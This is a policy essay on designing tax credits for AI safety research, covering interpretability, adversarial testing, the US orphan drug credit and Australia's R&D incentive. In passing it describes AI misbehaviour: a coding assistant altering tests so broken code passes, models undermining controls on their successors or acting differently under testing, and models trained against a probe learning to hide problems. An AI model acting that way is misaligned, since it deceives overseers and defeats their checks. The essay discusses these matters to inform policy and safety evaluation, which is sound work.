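A list should also make costs easier to forecast, because a finance ministry can look up what companies spend on a named activity. For human ratings, though, recent growth suggests that such forecasts can be far too low. The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reports that Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training rose in a year from between $5 million and $10 million to almost $1 billion. A forecast based on the earlier figure would have put the cost of a 25% credit on those sales at no more than $2.5 million a year. If every customer qualified, the actual cost would be close to $250 million.

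Cheap AI ratings could lower that figure just as quickly. A government can forecast spending on settled activities much more accurately, but companies are also more likely to pay for those activities without a credit.

### Narrower wording

The simplest fix is to replace "learning from human feedback" with something like "learning from human feedback on tasks that people cannot reliably judge", though the drafters would then have to define "reliably".

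Drafters of the list might use the rate at which raters agree to decide which tasks qualify. This rate is easy to measure but a bad test. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so a rule that admitted any task with less than 80% agreement would include ordinary chatbot tuning. People often disagree about which of two summaries is better because their tastes differ, even when neither summary contains a hidden mistake.

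A better test would be to plant known errors in a model's answers and measure what share of them ordinary raters miss. The task would qualify if raters missed more than, say, half. Product tuning would usually not qualify, since customers can tell whether they like an answer. The drawbacks are that a laboratory would have to run an experiment before it knew whether its project was eligible, and that it would have some reason to hire careless raters.

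Narrow entries also cover fewer projects before they become obsolete. If a careful entry costs $500,000 to write and saves $50,000 in advice and audit costs on each project, it has to cover ten projects to pay for itself. An entry on judges who see only part of an answer might cover two projects a year, so it would take five years to break even and could be obsolete by then.

### Scheduled review

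Researchers can revise an agenda quickly. The Singapore Consensus first appeared in 2025. Its contributors met again in May 2026 and published a new edition in July. They added a fourth main area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse that developers do not prevent. AISI likewise calls its wider research agenda a "snapshot in time".

But the 2026 edition still includes research on "proxies for humans based on human feedback and demonstrations". This is sensible in a research agenda, because nobody has solved the problem. If the agenda were used as a list of activities eligible for the tax credit, experts would have reviewed this entry ten years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and kept wording broad enough to cover product tuning.

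Reviewers of a tax list would therefore have to consider whether companies would do the work without the credit. Hendrycks and colleagues addressed a related question by rating how neglected each problem was. They rated adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand deliberate attacks, as the least neglected because it was among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. They warned that a popular problem can still have neglected parts, such as unforeseen attacks. A tax reviewer could use company spending to rate neglect in a similar way, and narrow a popular entry to its neglected parts instead of deleting it.

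The people most likely to know which methods have become routine often work for the companies that would claim the credit. Contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, for example, included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Such experts would probably be better at suggesting additions to the list than removals. Removing a listed item can also be difficult, as it was with Texas's tax exemption for pollution-control property.

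Frequent review also takes away some of the certainty that makes a list attractive. Suppose a project costs $10 million a year for three years, and the team sees a 30% chance at each annual review that its entry will disappear. The expected credit is:

$2.5 million × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7²) = $5.5 million

With a fixed list, it would be $7.5 million. Letting existing projects keep the rules they started under would restore the full amount. But laboratories would then hurry to start projects just before each review, and the government could go on paying for almost three years after dropping an activity from the list.

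### Expiry dates

If officials do nothing, an entry with an expiry date lapses, while an outdated entry under a scheduled review stays on the list.

If a 2017 list had included learning from human feedback with a five-year limit, the entry would have expired in 2022, the year OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for developers. That would have been excellent timing, but nobody could have predicted it in 2017. With a ten-year limit, which ARI proposes for its whole credit, the entry would still be in force and subsidizing commercial chatbots.

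The expiry date would also end support for the $10 million research project, which depends on the same entry as the $60 million of product tuning. Officials would need a narrower replacement ready by then. If they were as slow as the IRS was with its rules on the 1986 changes, useful entries would lapse through delay, and laboratories would learn not to rely on any entry close to expiry.

Requiring claimants to apply for renewal would give them a reason to act in time. But the laboratory in the example would gain $15 million a year more from renewing the broad wording than from a narrow replacement, so it could afford to spend several million dollars arguing against any change.

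## Interpretability and adversarial testing as listed activities

RLHF may be an unusual test of an activity list, because few research methods end up in a product that gains a million users in five days. Interpretability and adversarial testing are more typical entries. ARI's list includes interpretability, and Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's proposal covers both. Companies have also found commercial uses for both, although the effects so far have been smaller than RLHF's.

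### Looking inside a model

Developers choose a language model's design and training data, but not the billions of numbers that training produces, so they cannot look up why the model gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers look for the reasons in the model's internal activity.

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes what happens inside a model when someone asks it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A pattern of internal activity that represents Dallas triggers another that represents Texas, and the Texas pattern and the word "capital" together produce "Austin". Researchers call these patterns features and can strengthen or weaken one to see what changes. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

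Safety was an early reason for interpretability research. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 passage in which Anthropic researchers hoped that reverse engineering models would explain existing safety problems and perhaps help people anticipate those of future models.

Amodei says Anthropic has since used the tools in a practice audit. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire, an interpretability startup, would be one of four outside organisations assessing OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company.

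Interpretability tools are still weak. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested four interpretability techniques on 61 models trained to have known quirks. Performance was generally limited and often depended on extra help, such as a reference model for comparison. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that networks may be much less tangled than researchers had thought. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

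### Hungry Hungry Hippos

The best-known case of interpretability research influencing model design began with induction heads, small components of language models that Anthropic researchers studied. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. The researchers argued that this mechanism accounts for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

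Language models usually rely on attention, which compares each word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for attention. State space models avoid this by carrying forward a running summary of the text, but in 2022 they were noticeably worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the induction-head research to find out why. They tested small models on a task in which a special symbol appears twice in a string of letters, and the model has to recall what followed it the first time. A model with attention got every answer right, while two existing state space designs scored 36% and 7%.

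The researchers then designed a layer, H3, to recall and compare words as these tests required. It scored 100% on the same task. They also trained larger models on ordinary web text and measured perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain of the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

| Design | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
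|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces, an earlier design | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer, which uses attention throughout | 20.6 | Not applicable |

H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, and the version with two attention layers beat the transformer and could generate text 2.4 times as fast. But the older design did almost as well as H3 when it also had two attention layers. The idea taken from interpretability therefore improved the result by 3 points in the weaker version, but by only 0.2 in the version a company would have wanted. The extra speed came from the running summary, which earlier state space models already had.

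*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of the field, credits H3 as the first to close most of the gap, but H3 also lasted only a year before a more flexible approach replaced its fixed construction.

Anthropic's research on induction heads would have earned a credit under either a purpose test or a list of activities. The H3 project had no safety aim, so it would fail the purpose test, but it might still qualify under the list. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) counts work as interpretability-oriented if it aims to explain or analyse an AI model. Fu and colleagues began the H3 project by analysing why existing models failed, so a tax adviser could argue that at least that analysis met the definition.

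### Interpretability as a business

Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations. Mortgage lending is one example, because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. He mentions the plan partly to persuade competitors to invest in interpretability too.

In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Dario Amodei said that interpretability had no commercial value for the first four years Anthropic worked on it, and that he was only just starting to see some (transcript: The Singju Post, *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He offered this as proof of the company's commitment to safety, so he had a reason to play down any early commercial hopes. But if he is right, Anthropic's early work easily passes the but-for test.

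Investors now take the commercial prospects of interpretability seriously. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports that Goodfire raised the money at a $1.25 billion valuation. The company offers a "model design environment" that customers can use to improve models as well as monitor them.

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire gives the example of a model that learns mathematics from text written in pirate slang. Ordinary training teaches the model both, and Goodfire wants to use interpretability to make it learn only the mathematics. Blocking the pirate features fails because the model learns the slang another way, but Goodfire reports that other methods work. It expects this approach to let developers train models with fewer examples, which would improve capabilities as well as control.

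Goodfire has also trained a model to fabricate fewer facts. Its researchers built a probe that detects signs of fabrication in a model's internal activity, and used the probe's output as the reward in reinforcement learning. They ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model so that the model in training could not earn rewards just by changing the activity the probe was reading. According to Goodfire, the model fabricated less, and the probe could still detect its fabrications after training.

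Some safety researchers think it is a mistake to train a model to satisfy a detector, because the model may learn to hide a problem instead of losing it. Developers would then have one fewer reliable way to check for the problem. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, an online discussion, calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique". One participant argued that selecting what a model learns does not help, because training pressure will shift to the parts of the model that nobody understands.

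Goodfire acknowledges the tension. It suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing, but says that this is untried and that the most successful tools share some assumptions, so a model that evaded one might evade others. The probe result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, inventing facts, which is easier to check for than a hidden aim. A credit for interpretability could therefore pay for work that weakens other interpretability work.

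Interpretability has had mixed commercial success outside Goodfire too. Orgad and colleagues describe a robotics project that used interpretability to find and discard harmful training examples, and matched or beat the best previous results with a third of the data. They also report that simpler methods, such as rewording the prompt or retraining, often control a language model's behaviour better than interpretability does. In their view, successful applications make up a small fraction of the field's research.

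### Should researchers publish?

ARI's credit would require companies to publish their findings. Publishing interpretability research could spread capability gains as well as safety gains, and H3 helped prompt an argument over whether researchers should publish such work at all.

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, an online discussion, one participant argued that publishing would help safety more, because far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities. Another replied that understanding a network helps people align it and improve it about equally. On this view, current interpretability had almost no effect on capabilities only because it was not yet good enough to do much for alignment either.

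One commentator quoted in the discussion compared interpretability software to early cars, which became good through thousands of small changes by people who used them. He would accept AI capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could by then look inside their models fairly easily.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concluded from the H3 language model architecture that most good interpretability research should not be published, though it said H3 itself was unlikely to speed up AI much. A commenter replied that earlier papers had also credited interpretability for advances, but as far as he knew, none had contributed to the best models.

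The record so far supports the commenter, though it is weak evidence about better tools. The participant who linked alignment with capabilities was predicting what happens when interpretability works, and H3 comes from a time when interpretability mostly did not work. ARI would let companies redact their findings for security, but a rule for redacting capability gains would need someone to recognise those gains in advance.

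Another suggestion in the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discussion was to focus on how models represent values, because discoveries about models in general are more likely to help capabilities. A legislature could adopt this by listing "research on how models represent goals and values" instead of "interpretability". One participant objected that narrow research is good at solving known problems, while broad research may reveal problems nobody had thought to look for. A narrow entry would also have excluded the induction-head research, including whatever it contributed to safety.

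### Three interpretability claims

| Claim | Purpose-based definition | List naming "interpretability" |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a model for hidden aims before release | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Studying a medical model to find signs of disease | Does not qualify | Qualifies |
| Using a probe to train a chatbot to invent fewer facts | Depends on the reading of purpose | The probe qualifies, the training run may not |

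Anthropic's practice audit is a good model for the first claim. Customers do not ask for such audits, and the company uses them to look for dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing might miss.

The second claim resembles Goodfire's collaboration with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. The partners hope to find biological patterns that medical AI models may have captured and people have not noticed, and to develop diagnostic tools and personalised treatments. This is valuable research, but reducing risk from AI is not its main aim. The claim would still qualify under the activity list, and the company would not have to show any link to safety. It might also qualify under a purpose clause that mentioned only "harm", because the company could argue that a better understood model would make fewer dangerous mistakes.

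The chatbot claim is difficult under both definitions. Goodfire describes its work as guiding models to share human values, so a claim described that way would pass a test of declared purpose. It would probably fail the but-for test, because customers want accurate answers. Under a list, an examiner would have to decide where interpretability stops and ordinary training begins. Goodfire notes that interpretability tools used in training must be cheap to run, so most of the cost would probably be the training run. If the list entry covered training that uses interpretability, a company could add an inexpensive probe to a large training run and claim the credit for the whole run.

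### Finding, fixing and retraining

In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, a tester might try to persuade a chatbot to break its rules or place an AI agent in a simulated office where cheating would be easy.

The work now involves much more than questioning a finished chatbot. In November 2026, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. They planned to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them or on their successors, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce, another testing organisation, agreed to spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

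Apollo had argued two months earlier, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that testing only the final version of a model misses too much. A model can cause harm inside the company long before release. Some risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. A list entry for "testing a model before release" would therefore already be out of date. It might exclude a check of the monitoring system, because that is not a test of a model.

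Testing is also only the first of three steps, and the steps differ in who benefits. Suppose a coding assistant sometimes alters the tests it has to pass, so that broken code appears to work:

| Step | Safety | Product quality | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the failure | Reveals that the model will cheat | Explains why customers receive broken code | Little direct effect |
| Fixing it with a monitor that blocks altered tests | Limits the harm if the model keeps trying | Stops some bad code from reaching customers | Little effect |
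| Training the model on the failures | May remove the tendency or teach the model to hide it | Makes the assistant more dependable | May make it a better programmer |

In practice, projects mix interpretability with product development. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, describes how Goodfire traced a model's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested ways of correcting it without losing the broader improvements from training. Finding the cause was interpretability work, but correcting the behaviour was as much product development as safety work.

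Suppose the coding company spends $1 million finding failures, $1 million on the monitor and $8 million on retraining. If the list names only "adversarial testing", the company would get $250,000 at a 25% rate. If the entry also covered correcting the failures, it would get $2.5 million. Under a dominant purpose test it might get nothing, because programmers pay for code that works and the main purpose could therefore be commercial. An examiner who judged each step separately could still allow the $1 million spent finding failures.

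The narrow entry works well here because customers would have made the company fix the assistant anyway, and other developers could learn from the failures if the company published them. But some failures don't bother customers. If testers found that a model quietly weakened the monitoring of its successor, the company would have less commercial reason to pay for a fix. A purpose-based definition would cover that fix, but a list limited to testing would not.

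### A test of the tester

Apollo's investigation is clearly a safety project, and a laboratory that paid for similar work would qualify under both definitions. A shop that tries to trick its own chatbot into promising refunds it does not owe is clearly doing product work. The shop has a commercial reason for the test and no plan to reduce serious harm, so it would not qualify for a purpose-based credit, but it would qualify for an activity-based credit that lists adversarial testing.

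The conditions of the work may distinguish safety testing from routine product testing better than the method does. Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the limits and conditions of its work at OpenAI. A shop would have no reason to let outsiders publish the weaknesses of its refund policy. A list could therefore cover adversarial testing only when the tester is independent and free to publish, which an examiner can check from the contract. This would exclude good internal safety teams, and a company might choose a friendly tester, but it would exclude much routine product testing without requiring examiners to investigate motives.

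Laboratories could also test each other's models. The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* that the two companies once came close to agreeing to do this. Finding faults in a rival's model does not improve a laboratory's own products, though the laboratory may learn something useful about the rival.

Drafters would also need to specify what is being tested. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reports that OpenAI wants a substantial cybersecurity business and held early talks to buy Trail of Bits, a company that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. Using AI to attack ordinary software is adversarial testing in a plain sense, but it is a commercial use of an AI model that can make the software safer without making the model safer.

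### How the spillover compares

Interpretability influenced capability research faster than RLHF did, but its effect was much smaller. Anthropic's induction-head paper and the H3 paper that drew on it both appeared in 2022, whereas ChatGPT came five years after the RLHF experiments with robots and Atari games. Human feedback led raters to prefer a model over one more than a hundred times its size, while H3 modestly improved a design that others soon replaced.

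Researchers were finding meaningful neurons in image models between 2014 and 2020, but by Amodei's account interpretability only began to show commercial value around 2025. That value has grown quickly since. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than four times its February 2026 valuation.

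This price can't be compared directly with Habryka's $10 billion estimate for ChatGPT, which concerned investment across the whole industry. The price may also reflect demand for safety more than for better products, since OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. A company that urgently needs to know why its models misbehave will pay for interpretability without a credit. The work would pass a dominant purpose test because its aim is safety, but the credit would lead to very little extra research.

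Unlike interpretability, adversarial testing had a product use from the beginning. Any company that sells a chatbot needs to know how customers might break it, so a tax credit for listed activities would have paid for some routine work in its first year. The amounts would be modest as long as the list covered only finding failures and not retraining the model in response. Retraining would produce larger capability gains, and it is also where a laboratory could most easily present ordinary product development as a response to a safety test.

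Listing interpretability as an eligible activity would cost little today, much as listing "learning from human feedback" would have in 2017, because most of the spending still goes to research and the tools are not yet useful enough for products. The entry would need narrowing once developers start to use internal probes routinely in training their commercial models. Officials could look for this change in the claims, where spending under the heading would shift from researchers' salaries to computing for large training runs.

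## The US orphan drug credit and its patient threshold

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 rewards companies for developing drugs for rare diseases, such as Huntington's, that have too few patients to promise much profit. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel model their proposal on the Act's tax credit, which Arbel argues changed where drug companies spent their next dollar.

Congress first made this credit depend on a forecast of a drug's sales. In 1984 it began letting companies count patients instead.

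### What earns the credit

Section 45C of the tax code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Clinical testing expenses for certain drugs for rare diseases or conditions*, gives a company a credit for 25% of what it spends on clinical testing of a drug for a rare disease. Eligibility depends on both a purpose, treating a rare disease, and a listed activity, testing on people, so laboratory and animal research do not count. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must also designate the drug as an orphan before any costs qualify. Under IRS form instructions (1997), the tests must concern the disease named in the designation, and trials abroad generally do not count unless there are too few patients in the United States.

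The FDA decides whether a disease is rare, so an IRS examiner mostly has to check the designation, the dates and the invoices. The company also knows whether the disease qualifies before it pays for a trial.

Under the rule in LegalFix's *Certain expenses for which credits are allowable*, a company cannot also deduct the costs that the credit covers. On a $10 million trial, it receives a $2.5 million credit and deducts the other $7.5 million, which saves it about $1.6 million at the 21% corporate rate. Without the credit, it would deduct the full $10 million and save $2.1 million, so the credit's net value is about $2 million.

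Some trials also qualify for the general research credit. KPMG (2023) describes a Tax Court case about United Therapeutics, a drug company whose expenses met both definitions. A company cannot claim both credits for the same spending (PolicyRisk, *Clinical Testing Expenses for Certain Drugs for Rare Diseases or Conditions*). If Congress copied this rule for AI safety, a laboratory already earning 14% on its additional research would gain only 11 cents per dollar by claiming a 25% safety credit instead.

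The drug industry originally wanted a 90% orphan drug credit, but the Treasury objected and Congress settled on 50% (Arno, Bonuck and Davis, 1995, *Rare Diseases, Drug Development, and AIDS*). Congress kept renewing the credit for a few years at a time, let it lapse for 18 months from January 1995, and made it permanent in 1997. In 2017, the House tried to abolish it (Brennan, 2017, *Senate, House Agree to Cut Orphan Drug Research Credit in Half*). The Senate wanted to keep it but restrict claims for drugs already approved for common diseases. Congress eventually dropped that restriction and halved the rate.

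### From a sales forecast to a patient count

The 1983 definition covered any disease so rare that there was "no reasonable expectation" of recovering a drug's cost from US sales. This was close to a but-for test for a whole market, because companies are unlikely to develop a drug without help if none of them expects to recover its cost. But the claimant held the best evidence of expected sales.

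Companies had to give the IRS financial data to show that a drug would make little money. Arno and colleagues say the industry pushed for a patient count to avoid this scrutiny. Kesselheim (2010), in *Innovation and the Orphan Drug Act, 1983-2009*, agrees that manufacturers were wary of showing their projections to the government, but adds that the test was difficult to apply. NORD, the main American rare disease charity, goes further in *Trends in Orphan Drug Costs and Expenditures Do Not Support Revisions* (2017), saying there was no objective way to apply the test.

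Congress added the patient count in October 1984 through the *Health Promotion and Disease Prevention Amendments of 1984*. A disease now counted as rare if it affected fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, and companies needed a sales forecast only for more common diseases. The number came from narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis. People believed that each affected about 200,000 Americans, and companies had been unwilling to make drugs for either. The threshold was therefore a rough guess at commercial appeal.

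The 1984 law changed the FDA's definition but left the old one in the tax code. Congress updated the tax code two years later and backdated the change to 1983. Some companies could then claim the credit for trials they had already run. The credit cannot have encouraged those trials unless the companies had expected the change.

### Easier to apply, with different errors

An official can check a patient count against medical statistics without asking a company what it expects to charge. Companies clearly preferred the patient count, since by 1991, according to Arno and colleagues, none had applied under the financial test that remained for common diseases. A later review by the HHS Office of Inspector General, *The Orphan Drug Act*, found that designated products met the patient limit, most of them easily, and recommended no changes. The review relied partly on a survey of companies and patient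 groups, which had little reason to complain about an easy test.

But sales also depend on price and on how long each patient takes the drug. Arno and colleagues give examples, and 1992 Senate testimony reproduced in Knowledge Ecology International's *Excerpts from “Comments on the Orphan Drug Act and Government Sponsored Monopolies”* (1992) covers growth hormone:

| Drug and condition | Patients | Price per patient per year | Annual sales |
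|---|---|---|---|
| Adagen, for a severe immune deficiency | Fewer than 50 worldwide | $100,000 to $200,000 | Under $10 million |
| Ceredase, for Gaucher's disease | 2,000 to 3,000 | Up to $550,000 at first, then lower | Potentially $300 million |
| Protropin, a growth hormone for children | Perhaps 15,000 | Up to $30,000 | $157 million in 1990 |

All three were far below the threshold, but only Adagen looks like the unprofitable drug Congress had in mind.

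The patient count also depends on where one disease stops and another begins. According to the 1992 testimony, about 6.8 million Americans had cancer, but a company could claim the credit for ovarian cancer alone, which had an estimated 164,000 patients. Critics called this "salami slicing". The complaint is not always fair, since ovarian cancer and leukaemia are different diseases, but the FDA has to decide whether a division has a medical basis or only helps a company qualify.

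A patient count can also exclude a common disease for which no drug would make money. Congress kept the financial test for such cases, but the test is hard to apply, as it was for buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. Writing to the FDA, US Senator Shaheen (2019) explains that the drug received its orphan designation in 1994 because people expected only methadone clinics to use it. The law later allowed treatment in ordinary outpatient settings, and the market grew enormously. In 2017 the FDA approved a monthly injection called Sublocade, which inherited the designation because it contained the same active ingredient.

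A competitor objected, and in 2019 the FDA decided that it should never have granted the designation. *FDA to Revoke Orphan Designation for Opioid Addiction Drug Sublocade* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the original forecast assumed that 104,000 people would use the drug and that the market would not grow for seven years. With slightly different assumptions, the forecast would have shown a profit. Citeline's *US FDA Revokes Orphan Drug Designation For Indivior's Sublocade* describes the decision, made 25 years after the designation, as the first of its kind.

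### How much research did the Act produce?

*Hopes, Fears for Orphan Drug Act* (Usdin, 2023) reports that the FDA approved more than 600 orphan drugs in the Act's first 40 years, compared with 10 in the decade before it. Kesselheim's earlier figures, taken from FDA records, show a smaller increase. Between 1967 and 1983, 34 approved drugs would have met the orphan definition, or about two a year. From 1983 to 2009 there were 347 orphan approvals, or about 13 a year, although this counts some drugs more than once, including growth hormone, which accounts for 16.

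These before-and-after counts measure approvals, not research. A study of approvals from 1983 to 1995, summarised by Kesselheim, found that the drugs had spent about eight years in clinical development on average, so many of the early successes must have been in trials before the Act existed. Some were even further along. Bush (1990) cites a leprosy treatment that doctors had known to be effective for more than 14 years, but which no company sold until the Act made it worthwhile. Bringing it to market benefited patients, but most of the research was already done.

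Another study in Kesselheim's review found that orphan drugs rose from 17% of all approvals in 1984–88 to 31% in 2004–08. The number of new orphan drugs stayed fairly constant over the period, so the share rose mainly because companies won fewer approvals for other drugs. The increase is therefore not clear evidence of the shift in spending that Arbel describes.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the tax credit. The Act also gives a company seven years of exclusive rights to sell an approved orphan drug for its designated disease, as well as access to research grants. Arno and colleagues consider exclusivity the strongest incentive, and Bush attributed much of the Act's success to it. The 18-month lapse in the 1990s left exclusivity in place, but it is a weak test of the tax credit alone. Companies may well have expected Congress to restore the credit, and a gap that short would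 be hard to see in approvals that take eight years or more.

### AZT, from designation to sales

Burroughs Wellcome made AZT, an antiviral drug for AIDS. By 1985 the FDA had designated it an orphan drug because AIDS then affected fewer than 200,000 Americans. That year the company asked for a second designation, for AIDS-related complex, a term doctors then used for illness caused by HIV in people who had not yet developed AIDS.

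The FDA believed that AIDS-related complex affected more than 200,000 people, so it asked the company for the financial information that the law required. The company declined. In 1987 it obtained a designation for *advanced* AIDS-related complex instead, even though the head of the FDA's antiviral division complained that the company was dividing patients into arbitrary groups.

The FDA approved AZT in March 1987. The initial price was $10,000 per patient per year, and doctors also prescribed it outside its approved uses. By mid-1994, AZT sales had passed $2 billion.

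The official number of Americans with AIDS passed 200,000 in 1993, but AZT kept its designation because eligibility depends on the facts on the day a company applies. Under a 1994 bill in Congress, eligibility would also have depended on the projected number of patients three years later. This might have excluded some AIDS drugs, but it would have brought back the forecasting that the patient count was meant to avoid.

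### Did the successful drugs need a subsidy?

Henry Waxman, the congressman who introduced the original Orphan Drug Act bill in the House, later called the Act "almost too successful" because it covered several drugs with sales of $200 million a year or more (Waxman, 1994, *Introduction of the Orphan Drug Act Amendments of 1994*). He thought companies would have developed these drugs without it.

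Growth hormone supports his argument better than AZT does. Five manufacturers were already developing versions in the early 1980s, and Arno and colleagues infer that they expected to profit without a subsidy. Genentech spent about $45 million developing Protropin, its version, and sold an estimated $580 million worth by the end of 1991. In January 1987 its rival Eli Lilly told the FDA that if Protropin was an orphan, it had found its "Daddy Warbucks", the millionaire who takes in Little Orphan Annie. Two months later the FDA approved Lilly's own growth hormone, which also received orphan exclusivity.

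Defenders of the Act reply that companies can't know in advance which drugs will succeed. An early study cited by Kesselheim found that 25 of 40 orphan drugs had annual sales below $1 million, while only three exceeded $100 million. If the government withdrew its support from successful drugs, companies could expect less from new projects. Bush used a version of this argument in 1990 when he vetoed a bill to end exclusivity once a disease passed 200,000 patients. The industry's trade association later testified that more than half its members would consider a cap on sales reason enough to avoid orphan research, according to Pink Sheet, though they had an obvious interest in saying so.

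This reply is only partly convincing for AZT. In 1985 nobody knew how far the epidemic would spread, but the FDA already thought the wider group of patients was too large to qualify. The reply fails for growth hormone, because five companies do not usually race to develop a product they expect to lose money on. The vetoed bill would have used such races as evidence by letting companies that developed the same drug simultaneously share the market.

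The tax credit was small compared with what these drugs earned. Even if all of Genentech's $45 million had qualified, the 50% credit would have been worth $22.5 million, or about 4% of sales to 1991. Most of the criticism concerned exclusivity and the high prices it allowed.

### What an AI safety credit could copy

An AI safety credit could most easily copy the orphan drug credit's rule that an expert agency must designate a method before any spending on it counts. Following the idea behind the vetoed bill, the agency could also check whether several companies are already developing the same method for their products. Training on human feedback would have failed that test soon after ChatGPT's release.

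Exclusivity would be a mistake for AI safety techniques, which do the most good when every laboratory can use them. Keeping competitors out raises an orphan drug developer's return because patients, and usually insurers, will pay for the drug. An AI safety credit would have to work without exclusivity, which was probably the Act's strongest incentive, so the 600 approvals are a poor guide to what the credit could achieve.

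The rarity of a disease also limits the credit's cost to the government, because a company can enrol only so many patients in a trial. An AI safety credit would have no similar limit on a claim for a large training run with an inexpensive probe attached.

The biggest difference is that AI safety has no equivalent of a patient count. The disease named in a trial establishes what the research is for, so the FDA only has to decide whether few enough people have it. Counting the people a safety project might protect would not separate good projects from bad ones, because any applicant could claim to protect everyone.

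An agency could instead set a spending threshold, for example by designating any research topic on which all AI companies together spend less than $50 million a year. Much like the 200,000-patient threshold, this would pick out work that the market neglects. It would not show that the work reduces risk, since companies also neglect useless research.

Companies could also divide up topics, much as Burroughs Wellcome divided up patients. Total spending on making coding assistants reliable is far above $50 million, but spending on "alignment of coding assistants for Portuguese-speaking accountants" is probably below that.

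## Australia's research incentive and its dominant purpose test

To qualify for Australia's R&D Tax Incentive, a company must have run its experiments for a particular purpose, and several companies have gone to court over what their purpose was. Australian officials therefore have to ask why a company ran its experiments, which is usually unnecessary when applying the orphan drug credit to a trial.

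The incentive is a tax offset, which works much like a credit. The Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 56, 2025-26* (2026) gives the current rates. A company with annual turnover below A$20 million generally gets an offset equal to its tax rate plus 18.5 percentage points. Larger companies get their tax rate plus 8.5 points on research spending up to 2% of their total spending, and plus 16.5 points on research spending above that. Because the offset replaces the ordinary deduction, the subsidy is only the points added to the tax rate.

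Companies register their activities with a government board, now called Industry Innovation and Science Australia (IISA). The tax office must accept any ruling the board makes on whether an activity qualifies. If the board has not ruled, the tax office can decide for itself, as a tribunal confirmed in a 2024 case described by Grant Thornton.

### Core and supporting activities

Section 355-25 of the Income Tax Assessment Act 1997 defines core activities as experiments that meet two conditions. First, existing knowledge cannot determine the outcome, so the company has to work systematically from a hypothesis to a conclusion. Second, the company must run the experiments "for the purpose of generating new knowledge", which can include a new or improved product.

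Section 355-30 defines supporting activities as those directly related to core activities. Most qualify without a purpose test. But an activity that produces goods or services, or is directly related to producing them, qualifies only if the company undertook it for the dominant purpose of supporting core activities. The same test applies to anything on the list of exclusions from core activities. An early Treasury draft of the law would have applied the dominant purpose test to all supporting activities.

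Suppose an AI laboratory runs an experiment on whether a new training method stops models from hiding their mistakes. It pays A$500,000 to raters who work only on the experiment, and their work counts as supporting work with no further test of purpose. The laboratory also tries the method in an A$10 million training run for the chatbot it sells. That run is directly related to producing a service, and the laboratory would have trained the chatbot anyway, so the run would almost certainly fail the dominant purpose test. A similar rule in a safety credit would block claims for a large training run with an inexpensive probe attached.

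The laboratory might do better to argue that the training run was itself the experiment, because officials apply a weaker purpose test to core activities. According to the official summary *AAT decision*, the board's view is that new knowledge must be "a significant or substantial purpose", so the activity can also have a commercial aim. The laboratory would still have to show that it could not have known the outcome in advance.

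The Act's stated object is to encourage research that companies "might otherwise not" do because the return is uncertain. This is the idea behind the but-for test, although neither definition requires a company to show it would have abandoned the work without the offset.

### The exclusions

Section 355-25 also lists activities that can never be core activities. Two of the exclusions depend expressly on purpose:

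| Excluded from core activities | Does the exclusion depend on purpose? |
|---|---|
| Market research, market testing and sales promotion | No |
| Exploring or drilling for minerals or petroleum | Yes, it applies if the aim is to find, locate or measure a deposit |
| Management studies and efficiency surveys | No |
| Research in social sciences, arts or humanities | No |
| Commercial, legal and administrative aspects of patents and licences | No |
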